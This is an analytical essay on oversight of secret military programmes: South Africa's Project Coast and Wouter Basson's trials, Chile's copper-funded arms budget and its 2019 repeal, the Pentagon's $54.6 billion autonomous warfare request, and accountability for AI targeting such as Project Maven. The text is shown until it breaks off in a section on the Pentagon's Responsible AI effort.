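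South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 January 1993. A week earlier, Knobel had advised the Minister of Defence to hide the military's new tear gas from the treaty's authorities and keep developing it in secret. By the end of the year, the American and British governments had raised concerns about the programme. Basson and Knobel said that both governments wanted to keep it from the African National Congress, which was expected to win the election of April 1994, but the commission could not establish the governments' motives. Both companies were privately owned by the end of 1993 and their military contracts had ended, so foreign pressure probably had more influence on what happened to the project's knowledge than on its production.

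The first government that all South Africans could vote for did not immediately open the files. Oppermann reported that in 1996 the head of the defence force refused to give a special parliamentary committee information about the project. That year, officials told the commission that the programme had been defensive. Project documents came to light in January 1997, when narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy and found trunks of them at an associate's home.

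Prosecutors and the intelligence service then persuaded the commission to delay questioning Basson. Two weeks before the hearings in June 1998, the government asked the commission to hold them behind closed doors, because it feared that public hearings would spread weapons knowledge and embarrass countries that had helped the programme. The commission refused, but it allowed a government lawyer to attend and object to dangerous disclosures. Basson went to court to avoid testifying and lost. He appeared before the commission for almost twelve hours on the last day of the hearings, but legal argument took up much of that time.

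Basson's criminal trial began in October 1999. On 11 April 2002 Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him on every charge. The judge believed soldiers' accounts of their own part in murders but not their claims that Basson had supplied the poisons, because they had a motive to save themselves from prosecution. He excluded charges over killings outside South Africa because he thought the court had no jurisdiction over them. Prosecutors had accused the judge of bias and asked him to withdraw, but he refused.

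Basson still faces disciplinary proceedings as a doctor. According to HPCSA's *An update on the case of Dr Wouter Basson*, a committee of the Health Professions Council of South Africa found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013. The High Court overturned the proceedings in 2019 because two committee members should have stepped aside, and the council failed to win an appeal. The council then started a new case, and Basson asked the court to stop it permanently. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) reports that Judge Irene de Vos rejected his request in 2026, so Basson, now 75 and still practising in Cape Town, must answer four charges. They concern the large-scale production of drugs and tear gas, the filling of mortar bombs with CR, substances for tranquillising captives, and suicide capsules for soldiers. If the council finds him guilty, he can no longer practise.

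### Deceived, or unwilling to know

One explanation is that Basson misled his superiors. He controlled the minutes, answered questions about his own spending and was often the only source for what the project had achieved. Some people, particularly du Plessis, had few other ways to learn the truth. Du Plessis saw a sale plan but not the family and business ties behind it. However, the court did not find that Basson had committed fraud. After his arrest, his superiors also had good reason to blame him, and he had good reason to say he was following orders.

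The evidence that senior officers preferred not to know is stronger. Hartzenberg summarised Knobel's account of the purchasing arrangement, roughly, as saying that he offered money for results and asked no questions about methods. Knobel was a doctor and could have learned what the laboratories were doing. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found him and the military command grossly negligent for funding work they did not understand and had made no effort to understand. It also found that the committee had known about the large-scale production of street drugs and had not asked why it was necessary.

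Jan Lourens, an engineer who had overseen the manufacture of assassination weapons, testified that he warned Knobel about them. Knobel replied that the offensive work was not his project and that Basson answered to a different line of command for it. When Lourens tried to see the Minister of Defence, the minister referred him back to Knobel, who sent him to Liebenberg. There, Lourens was told, "You must remember those toys are mine, I want them back."

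Neither explanation fits every superior, because Liebenberg evidently knew about the weapons. Basson did not need to deceive him, and Knobel could avoid responsibility by treating the matter as Liebenberg's. In Feaver's terms, better detection would have achieved little while Liebenberg, who had the power to punish, wanted the work to continue. It might have helped the finance staff more, since they wanted answers and could have withheld money.

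Apartheid South Africa was not a democracy, which limits comparison with countries that are. The state denied most of its people the vote, including most of those whom the project threatened. Ministers answered mainly to white voters, many of whom feared the liberation movements and might have supported much of the programme if they had known about it. It is therefore hard to say how far Project Coast evaded elected leaders and how far it served them. The audit failures are easier to compare, because a democratic legislature would also learn nothing about a laboratory from a form signed by the right official.

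## Chile's copper law: an arms budget outside the annual vote

Project Coast drew on a secret defence account. Chile's armed forces also bought equipment from secret accounts, but the Reserved Copper Law (Law 13.196) of 1958 automatically paid a share of the country's copper income into theirs. Chile's dictatorship gave the law its final form, and this budget autonomy then continued under elected governments for 29 years, until Congress repealed the law in 2019.

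Chile had earmarked money for weapons before the copper law. According to Carrasco Astudillo (2025), in *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas*, a 1938 law set aside 90 per cent of the rent from certain state lands in the far south, mainly for war material. The copper law followed a confrontation with Argentina over the islet of Snipe in 1958, and initially imposed a 15 per cent tax on copper mining profits.

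### A share of sales with a guaranteed minimum

The military government of General Augusto Pinochet, which ruled from 1973 to 1990, rewrote the law several times. Under the final version, the armed forces received 10 per cent of the foreign income that Codelco, the state copper company, earned from exporting copper and its by-products. Codelco owed this share of its export sales even if it made little profit. If it exported copper worth $2 billion that had cost $1.9 billion to produce, it would have owed $200 million, twice its profit.

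The law also guaranteed the armed forces at least $180 million a year, adjusted from 1987 for changes in American wholesale prices. If the copper share fell short, the Treasury had to pay the difference. Carrasco Astudillo says a 1987 law raised this minimum from $90 million, but according to the notes to the official text in Diario Oficial (2016), the government gazette, it was a 1985 law.

The Treasury paid the money in equal thirds into separate accounts for the army, navy and air force, regardless of which most needed new equipment. A service could draw on its account only with authorisation from the Superior Council of National Defence, a government body whose members included the finance minister. The services could spend the money only on buying and maintaining military equipment.

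Nearly every stage of the funding was secret. The accounts were secret, and the money did not appear in the nation's general accounts. The government authorised spending by reserved decree, which avoided the legal check that the Comptroller General, the state auditor, makes before most decrees take effect. The Comptroller could audit the funds only in secret. The law was also secret, and the government printed its amendments in restricted editions of the gazette. The official text became public in December 2016, after six deputies had proposed a bill to release it.

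### Two years of copper prices

Copper averaged about $1,560 a tonne in 2002 and about $6,720 in 2006. The table assumes that Codelco exported 1.5 million tonnes in each year, roughly its output at the time. Actual payments also depended on by-products and the terms of each sale, so the table only illustrates how the formula worked.

| | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Average copper price per tonne | $1,560 | $6,720 |
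| Income from 1.5 million tonnes | $2,340 million | $10,080 million |
| Military share (10 per cent) | $234 million | $1,008 million |
| Each service's third, before deductions | $78 million | $336 million |

The military share more than quadruples, although the calculation doesn't include Chile's neighbours or the condition of its ships. In Niskanen's model, an agency must at least offer the legislature something in return for its budget, but under the copper law the money arrived before anyone had proposed a purchase.

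The guaranteed minimum protected the arms budget when the copper price fell. At $1,000 a tonne, the copper share would have been $150 million, and the Treasury would have had to add at least $30 million to reach the minimum.

The law had no matching limit for good years. When the copper share exceeded $195 million, 45 per cent of the excess went to repaying renegotiated debts, 50 per cent to equipment and 5 per cent to the Defence Council. Once the services had repaid those debts, the equipment share rose to 95 per cent. On the 2006 figures, the excess would have been $813 million, of which about $772 million would then have gone to equipment and none would have returned to the general budget.

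### Why elected governments kept the law

Pinochet gave up the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army until 1998, and the Senate had unelected members until 2006. A government that tried to take the copper money from the military would have angered the army and might well have lost the vote in the Senate. AthenaLab (2023), a Chilean research centre, describes the funding of military equipment as one of the two main issues in civil-military relations from the last years of the dictatorship through the next two decades. When the government eventually proposed repealing the law, it wrote that distrust between civilians and the military had been disappearing, which suggests that this distrust had helped keep the law in place.

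Presidents could also tolerate the law more easily than legislators could, because their ministers of defence and finance had to approve the services' spending by decree. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence took over the Defence Council's powers.

Between 1965 and 1970, President Eduardo Frei Montalva's government refused to release about $69 million of the reserved arms funds, including $30.7 million for the air force. Carrasco Astudillo quotes the scholar Emilio Meneses, who called this illegal. Carrasco Astudillo also links poor military funding to a revolt in 1969, when General Roberto Viaux shut himself in a Santiago barracks with the Tacna Regiment to put pressure on the government.

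Under the copper law, civilian control could therefore be fairly strong even though elected control as a whole was weak. Ministers could refuse a purchase, but the money stayed in the military's accounts. Congress could not cut it or redirect it to schools or hospitals through the annual budget. Congress could still change the law, but for years that was politically much harder than cutting a budget line.

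From 2015, journalists, legislators and judges investigated army personnel and suppliers over false invoices the army had paid with copper-law money. A false invoice can pass an audit that, like Project Coast's, checks only paperwork. The copper law also kept out people who might have noticed something wrong, such as a rival supplier who could have compared an invoice with a published contract.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, however. The law let the Comptroller choose his own procedures for these funds, which allowed him to check warehouses as well as documents. The army's internal auditors presumably had better access. A public budget would have given outsiders more to examine, but someone would still have had to look for the equipment.

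### The repeal and its two funds

The conservative Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018) reported a consensus that arms spending should not depend on the volume and price of Chile's copper exports. The government also argued that funding for weapons and funding for their running costs came from separate, uncoordinated sources, so a service could acquire equipment without a proper plan for operating it.

Law 21.174 of September 2019 repealed the copper law and created two funds. Codelco continues to pay the levy during a long transition, but the money now goes into the general budget. The Multi-year Fund for Strategic Defence Capabilities pays for weapons, the buildings they need and their upkeep, under a four-year investment programme. The Strategic Contingency Fund is mainly for war, a serious international crisis or equipment destroyed in a disaster. The multi-year fund was to receive 55 per cent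 of one copper-law account's balance at the end of 2017, and the contingency fund 20 per cent.

The annual budget then adds a base contribution to the multi-year fund, which cannot be lower than the average of the previous six years' contributions. The armed forces therefore still have a guaranteed minimum, but it no longer depends on copper. Libertad y Desarrollo (2024), a Chilean think tank, credits the new system with matching money to the armed forces' missions and replacing piecemeal planning.

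The government published the detailed rules only in February 2026, more than six years after the repeal. The regulation, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba reglamento de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas de la defensa nacional* (2026), puts a council of five government representatives in charge of planning the multi-year fund's finances. Three come from the Ministry of Defence, one represents the finance minister and one the President. Decisions need only three votes, so the defence ministry's representatives can make them alone. The commanders of the services had a vote over one of the copper-law accounts but no longer have a vote of their own, and Congress has no seat on the council.

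A service that wants to buy equipment first submits the project to the Ministry of Defence. If the ministry approves it, the defence and finance ministers sign a reserved decree that gives the total cost and the payments for each year. The service then requests each payment, with supporting documents. Ministry officials check the request against the annual cash plan and the balance left under the decree, and the finance ministry's budget office instructs the Treasury to release the money.

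Each service must also report monthly on its spending and the physical progress of its purchases. This improves on checking invoices alone, but the reports go to the Ministry of Defence. The spending decrees are still exempt from the Comptroller's advance legal check, although the government must now register them with the Comptroller. A clause making the head of each service responsible for controlling its use of the money will not take effect until 2029.

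The 2019 law also required the President to propose a separate law on how the services choose suppliers. The budget office's *Informe Financiero* (Dipres, 2020) describes a bill that would make public tenders the normal method and give the Comptroller and Congress oversight of purchases. Arms purchases still follow a 2004 decree from the copper-law period, which the 2026 regulation keeps in use until new purchasing rules take effect.

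### Steady money and the annual vote

The armed forces have a good case for predictable funding. A warship or combat aircraft may serve for 20 to 30 years, and the country must maintain it throughout. A government that cuts spending in quiet years may not have time to rearm when a crisis comes. Carrasco Astudillo quotes a former minister, Julio Philippi, who recalled that Chile was completely disarmed when the 1958 crisis began. But the copper law guaranteed only a minimum, and anything above it rose and fell with the copper market.

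According to Carrasco Astudillo, the budget laws for 2022, 2023 and 2024 suspended the new mechanism, so the funds existed only in name. The 2025 law postponed only the transfer to the contingency fund. He acknowledges that military projects still received money during these years, so the harm was mainly to long-term planning.

Retired officers saw the suspension as a broken promise. Unofar's *Inconsistencias con las instituciones de la defensa nacional* complains that the 2019 agreement was meant to protect arms funding from political pressure and the annual budget debate. Carrasco Astudillo thinks the suspension may have been unconstitutional because an annual budget should not override a permanent law, though he concedes that the Constitutional Court now allows this for a limited time. The officers' complaint is also evidence that elected leaders had regained some control, since Congress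 approved the postponements in public laws, whereas Frei Montalva had withheld the money.

Payments became more regular in 2025. Dipres' *Ley de Presupuestos año 2025* provides for a transfer of $488.4 million from central government to the multi-year fund, and Dipres' *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos año 2026* proposes $480.4 million, less than 2 per cent lower. Two years are too few to prove that the system is stable, but the services can plan around sums like these more easily than around the price of copper.

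Congress's annual vote gives it little control over this money. The Chilean constitution lets legislators reduce spending in the President's budget bill, but not spending that a permanent law has fixed. If they do not finish within 60 days, the President's bill takes effect. Dipres' *Información complementaria de gastos establecidos por leyes permanentes* lists $488.4 million of the fund's $490.3 million for 2026 as fixed by the 2019 law. On that classification, legislators acting alone could cut less than half of 1 per cent. The budget also records this money as a purchase of financial assets, because it goes into the fund first, so legislators cannot tell from the entry which weapons the fund will eventually buy.

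Legislators have other sources of information. The defence committees of Congress examine the subject before the budget debate, and the law gives Congress a part in reviewing defence policy and plans. But the government can use the contingency fund to buy equipment earlier than planned, and it then only has to tell the committees about the purchase in general terms, in a secret session. This may leave members little better able to judge the purchase than Senator Rockefeller was after his NSA briefing.

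Congress could have a more useful vote if it approved the four-year investment programme, which the defence minister now approves. Legislators would compare the planned weapons with other uses of the money before the services signed long contracts, and funding would remain steady.

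## The Pentagon's autonomous warfare organisation and its $54.6 billion request

Chile's armed forces had a permanent claim on copper income. The Pentagon's 2026 request to Congress was more limited. It sought a single sum of $54.6 billion for drones and other autonomous weapons, to be spent over up to five years. Nearly all of it was to come through a special procedure instead of the annual defence budget. The organisation at the centre of the request had received about $226 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. By early December, Congress had not approved the $54.6 billion.

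### From Replicator to a planned command

The organisation grew out of Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in battle. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025. The programme later became part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which some official documents call the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news article, quotes Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, as saying that DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small unmanned boats, while a separate programme focused on the smallest drones.

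AI already helps to choose targets for such weapons. At a hearing in May 2026, covered in Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace it had not foreseen when it wrote its main policy on such weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy needed updating.

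On 30 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a larger successor, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation to do so. An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, would lead it.

The command would be unusual in its power to buy weapons. A combatant command normally directs operations with forces that the army, navy and other services raise, train and equip. The new command would have "service-like" authority over acquiring and fielding autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's (2026) report on a speech Hegseth gave in October. Special Operations Command already buys some of its own equipment, but Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale".

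Letting one organisation choose, buy and use its own weapons could shorten the time between a complaint from the field and a better drone. It could also deprive Congress of a second opinion. When a different organisation buys the weapon, the one that fights with it has reason to complain if it fails. An organisation that chose the weapon itself has less reason to tell legislators that it chose badly, and few outsiders could contradict it. That would make it harder to follow Weber's advice to let experts check one another.

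### One request, several totals

Press reports give several figures for the request. Most of the differences come from rounding or from leaving out the small part in the regular budget. *Top DAWG & SAWC*, a trade article, puts that part at $1 billion and the total at $54.6 billion.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $225.9 million | DAWG's money for fiscal 2026 |
| $1 billion | the part of the 2027 request in the regular annual budget |
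| $53.6 billion | the part that depends on the special procedure, often rounded to $54 billion |
| $54.6 billion | both parts together, often rounded to $55 billion |
| "roughly $50 billion" | Hegseth's figure in October for autonomous and robotic systems under the special procedure |

On these figures, 98 per cent of the money lay outside the annual budget. The total is about 242 times what DAWG received in 2026, but that probably exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and maintenance, and that the request consolidated existing work as well as expanding it. So some of the money would presumably have gone to drone programmes elsewhere in the department.

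It was still an enormous sum for a little-known office, given that the request for the entire Marine Corps was $57.2 billion. Verkkouutiset found no details in the Pentagon's budget document of how DAWG would use its share, so legislators had little basis for judging whether the amount was right.

Totals for the whole defence budget also vary. The administration wanted about $1.5 trillion, made up of $1.15 trillion in regular funding and $350 billion through the special procedure. The Senate's main defence spending bill comes to only $1.07 trillion because other bills fund military construction and nuclear weapons.

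### How reconciliation works

Congress normally funds the Pentagon through annual appropriation bills. The appropriations committees write these bills after reviewing detailed requests, and attach reports explaining what each sum is for. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster such a bill, holding it up unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. This usually gives the minority party some say over the defence budget.

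Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority, avoiding a filibuster. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution, which does not go to the President. It instructs particular committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit by set amounts, and the committees write a bill to carry out these instructions. Senators may force a long series of votes on amendments, sometimes overnight, but they cannot delay the bill indefinitely.

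The money in a reconciliation law is usually "mandatory", which means the law itself provides it, without an annual appropriation. For defence, the armed services committees write that part of the law, so the appropriators lose their usual role. A Senate rule also allows members to strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, which makes it hard to attach reporting duties or limits on how the Pentagon may use a weapon.

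The administration had a political reason to use reconciliation. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026 but did not have 60 votes in the Senate, and many Democrats opposed the war with Iran. Hegseth said he would prefer the regular budget process but would use reconciliation if that failed. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon also argued that reconciliation allows more flexibility for large, one-time investments in new technology.

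### Five years of money and the yearly vote

DAWG could have taken up to five years to spend the money, or as little as two if necessary. Annual bills also let the Pentagon spread some spending over several years. Research money usually lasts two years and money for most equipment lasts three, but money for training and operations generally expires after one. The DAWG request covered all of these.

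Suppose the organisation spent the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, or $10.7 billion a year, and also received $1 billion a year in regular appropriations. If Congress became dissatisfied in the second year and refused the regular money, the organisation would lose less than 9 per cent of its income that year. If it were funded annually, the same refusal would cut off nearly all its money.

Congress could still take back unspent money by passing a new law, but the President could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. Once Congress has provided several years' money, a programme's critics have to persuade it to act, whereas under annual funding a President who wants the programme to continue has to do so. In Feaver's terms, this lowers the penalty for ignoring Congress. The Pentagon planned to reduce spending after the first years, so Congress would probably have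 regained some influence towards the end, after the most important purchases.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reported that President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion package before then. If they had done so, an outgoing majority would have funded the programme for longer than the next Congress will sit. That would have been lawful, since its members were still in office, but it would have left the winners of the election with much less to decide.

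### The precedent of 2025

Republicans had already used reconciliation once to fund defence. In the summer of 2025 they passed Trump's tax and spending law, Public Law 119–21, which included roughly $150 billion for the military. Committee chairmen asked the Pentagon for a spending plan only after the law had passed.

In the annual process, the Pentagon has to explain a request while legislators can still reduce it. A chairman who asks for an explanation after Congress has granted the money depends much more on the department's goodwill, because he can hold a hearing or threaten next year's budget but can't withhold that money. The chairmen belonged to the President's party and supported the spending, so their request for information is good evidence that even sympathetic overseers lacked it.

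The law also weakened the argument that reconciliation is faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for having obligated (committed, usually by signing a contract) only half of the money almost a year after Congress passed the law. The committee found this slower than for ordinary appropriations. Some delay is natural when a department suddenly receives $150 billion, but a further $350 billion might have caused the same problem on a larger scale.

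The committee has its own interest here, because reconciliation takes decisions away from it. Its figures still deserve attention, because the committee's Republican majority, including defence subcommittee chair Senator Mitch McConnell, wanted to spend more on defence.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument comes from recent wars. Drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine, and Iran has used cheap ones against American forces. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. He added that a drone can hold a dangerous position in place of a soldier. Hegseth's broader lesson from Ukraine was that victory depends less on any one type of drone than on how quickly an army can adapt.

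Slow purchasing is a serious handicap in that kind of war. If the enemy learns to jam a drone's radio within weeks, a replacement that must wait for the next annual budget may arrive too late. Senate appropriators agreed with much of this. In their statement, they criticised slow purchasing of new technology and the failure to fully apply lessons from modern battlefields. They disagreed mainly about how to fund a solution.

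The Pentagon also argues that one organisation should coordinate work now scattered across the services. Jay Hurst, its acting comptroller, the official in charge of its budget, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on fitting it together. Central direction could prevent the army and navy from buying drones that cannot communicate with each other. It could also help Congress by giving it one set of officials to question.

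Niskanen's objection to merging agencies with similar tasks partly applies here. If the army, navy and special forces each test a similar drone, a committee can ask why one paid twice as much as the others. It could make fewer such comparisons if a single command bought all the drones. But competition also costs money, and the services have had years to show that they could field drones quickly without central direction.

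It is harder to see why these arguments require five years of money outside the annual budget. Congress could approve a flexible drone fund each year and demand frequent reports. The Pentagon points out that manufacturers want steady orders, but the Senate appropriators used the same point to argue for annual funding. They objected especially to a request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multi-year munitions contracts, calling it "at best, a contradiction in terms". They also noted that stopgap laws that extend annual funding do not extend programmes that depend on reconciliation.

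### Reorganisation before the money arrived

The Pentagon began reorganising without waiting for Congress to settle the budget. It had placed DAWG under Special Operations Command in 2025. When Hegseth announced the new command, he also created Project Agincourt to prepare for it over the following year. He chose Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted member of the Navy SEALs, to lead the project. The services were to start creating career paths for autonomous warfare specialists.

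Two weeks later, on 14 October, a senior Pentagon official announced that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare within Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which relays a report from an American defence publication, says the task force will support Project Agincourt and help prepare for the planned command. The organisation named in the budget request was therefore being absorbed before Congress had voted on its money. Senate appropriators still assigned drone money to DAWG in the bill they released in November.

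These steps do not show that the Pentagon defied Congress. A secretary of defense has considerable freedom to arrange offices and task forces, and Hegseth's department acknowledged that it needed legislation for the full command. Hegseth also backed the reorganisation, so civilian control was intact. But by the time Congress decides whether to create the command, the command may already have staff, a designated commander and plans that depend on it. Rejecting it would then mean dismantling what the Pentagon had already set up.

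Money remained an obstacle. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the command's start-up funds were to come from the reconciliation bill, which was already in doubt.

### What Congress did with the request

Congress was open to a drone command. In June 2026, more than three months before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence policy bill with a provision it described as "permitting the establishment" of a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Staff members said in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) that senators wanted some centralisation because warfare was changing so quickly.

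The committee's version was more modest than Hegseth's. It would give the command "limited acquisition authorities" and some powers over testing, and staff expected the command to eventually hand the job of building up drone forces to the services. The bill leaves out everything in the $350 billion request and contains rules on autonomous weapons, including some on what the Pentagon must report.

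The same bill would remove the separate legal basis of the Space Development Agency and the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, two semi-independent bodies that buy space systems. The Secretary of the Air Force could then merge their work with the rest of the Space Force's purchasing. Senators were thus prepared to give a new drone command some buying powers while ending the legal protection of two older specialist buyers. The power these two lost would go to the service's civilian leaders, not back to Congress.

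Congress was much less generous in its funding votes. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provided $1 billion for DAWG, matching the amount requested in the regular budget. House appropriators called the wider reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". In July House Republicans proposed a reconciliation plan with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the $350 billion request, and the House adopted the resolution by two votes. *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) put the July plan at $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence together. According to MeriTalk, the $60 billion was largely for replacing munitions and paying for current conflicts, so little of it would have gone to the drone programme. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections.

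After the elections, Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum, but many Republicans disagreed. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that House members would not support the package without spending cuts to offset it. Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full amount was "not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*. He thought about $100 billion might pass. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, would not say whether he had the votes in CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. By late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the package's prospects had reached a dead end.

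On 16 November, Senate appropriators proposed an alternative bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG. Even if this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total would be about 7 per cent of the $54.6 billion the administration wanted. The committee also spread the drone money across the services to keep drones a priority for all of them, whereas the Pentagon had proposed a single fund.

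The bill's total almost exactly matched the administration's regular request, so the committee must have cut other items to make room. It also added budget and reporting requirements to get details from the Pentagon sooner. But the bill was only a proposal, and according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the committee's chair had not announced when members would debate it.

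IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the year's 12 spending bills had become law by 30 November. The government was running on a stopgap law that was due to expire on 11 December. Stopgaps generally continue the previous year's rate of spending, and DAWG's was tiny compared with its request. The White House asked for exceptions for missile defence and two submarine programmes, among other military needs.

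On 3 December Thune took the first procedural step towards another stopgap. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that the measure might also include the defence policy bill, whose final text was not yet public. Democrats were offering emergency defence money in return for limits on the war with Iran. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026) describes this money as meant for munitions and other military supplies. The $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare was not part of the reported bargain. Trump had insisted on 2 December that Congress not cut his $1.5 trillion request, according to News' *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown* (2026).

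### A bid for autonomy, so far refused

The request was a bid for budget autonomy, which Congress had held in check as of early December 2026. Had it passed in full, the organisation could have bought weapons for several years with little risk from the annual budget vote. It would still have been less independent than Chile's armed forces under the copper law, because its money would eventually have run out and Congress would have approved the sum at least once.

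Elected leaders requested the money openly and legislators could refuse it, so "budget autonomy" is arguably too strong a term for the vote itself. A majority that funds a programme for five years is delegating, and it may have good reasons. After the vote, control would depend on whether legislators could follow the spending and stop it, and the 2025 law suggests that they would have had trouble with both.

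The refusal is also only modest evidence of effective oversight. House Republicans objected mainly to adding to the national debt, and appropriators mainly to the form of the funding. Members could raise either objection without knowing whether the drones worked or how much human supervision they needed. Congress might have approved a smaller request, or one with offsetting cuts, without learning anything more about the programme.

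Congress will have further chances to ask about the command. The target date for opening it is 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028, and Pentagon officials have said they may postpone some priorities to that year's budget. If reconciliation remains blocked, the new Congress will vote on much of the command's money before the command opens. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted a stopgap lasting into early 2027 to give her party as much influence as possible over the current year's money as well.

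## Who checks military AI inside the Pentagon, and what reaches Congress

Congress could hold back most of the $54.6 billion request for autonomous weapons on budgetary grounds alone. But to judge the AI systems already in use, it needs evidence that comes mainly from inside the Pentagon. The sources include the AI policy office, weapons testers, the inspector general and the officials who write the reports Congress requires. During 2025 and 2026, the military's use of AI grew very quickly, while some of the internal bodies that check it lost staff or stopped meeting.

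### Project Maven and the claims made for it

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help intelligence analysts, who could spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat. Its software scanned the video and alerted them to objects of interest, but this was of limited use while they still had to work across eight unconnected screens. So engineers joined military units to study how they made decisions, and built a wider system around that work. The Maven Smart System, which has more than 50,000 users, brings imagery, intercepted signals and other data into one display.

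Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces fighting Iran to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He considered it settled that this kind of warfare worked, and saw the remaining question as how to extend it to more than three million users.

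These are the department's own claims, and they are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the statement, Stanley wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. A cut from two days to ten seconds would make the work about 17,000 times faster, but a cut from two weeks to two hours would make it only 168 times faster. Stanley did not explain when either measurement started or stopped, and he may have meant different steps, such as recognising an object in an image and getting several headquarters to agree on a list of targets.

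The number of targets does not measure Maven's accuracy. An outsider testing it would need to know how many targets the system suggested, how many of its suggestions people rejected, how long they had to decide and what investigators later found at each site. The statement included no error rate, and even a low one would matter at this scale. If the military misidentified 1 per cent of 13,000 targets, it made 130 mistaken strikes, and at 0.1 per cent it made 13. A fair test would also compare Maven's error rate with that of analysts working without it, since people misidentify targets too and may do so more often.

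On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Military Times reported that American military investigators thought US forces had probably carried out the strike. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Months later, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Either an out-of-date list of buildings or faulty software could explain the mistake, and outsiders cannot tell which was to blame.

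At a later hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to review its strikes and record whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, proposed adding AI's role to the yearly report on civilian casualties that the law already requires. This modest change would help only if investigators could establish what the software had contributed. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can greatly alter its output, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

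The Pentagon's usual assurance is that a person makes the final decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person also needs enough time and information to disagree. The 13,000 targets average more than 170 a day over the 75 days between the first strikes and Stanley's testimony. We can infer little from that figure about the time spent on any one target without knowing how many people shared the work. The Pentagon could disclose that number without revealing anything about a particular strike.

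### An office that promotes AI and supervises it

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". The secretary of defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and monitoring. In 2022 the department drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of this work, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the tenets come from a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

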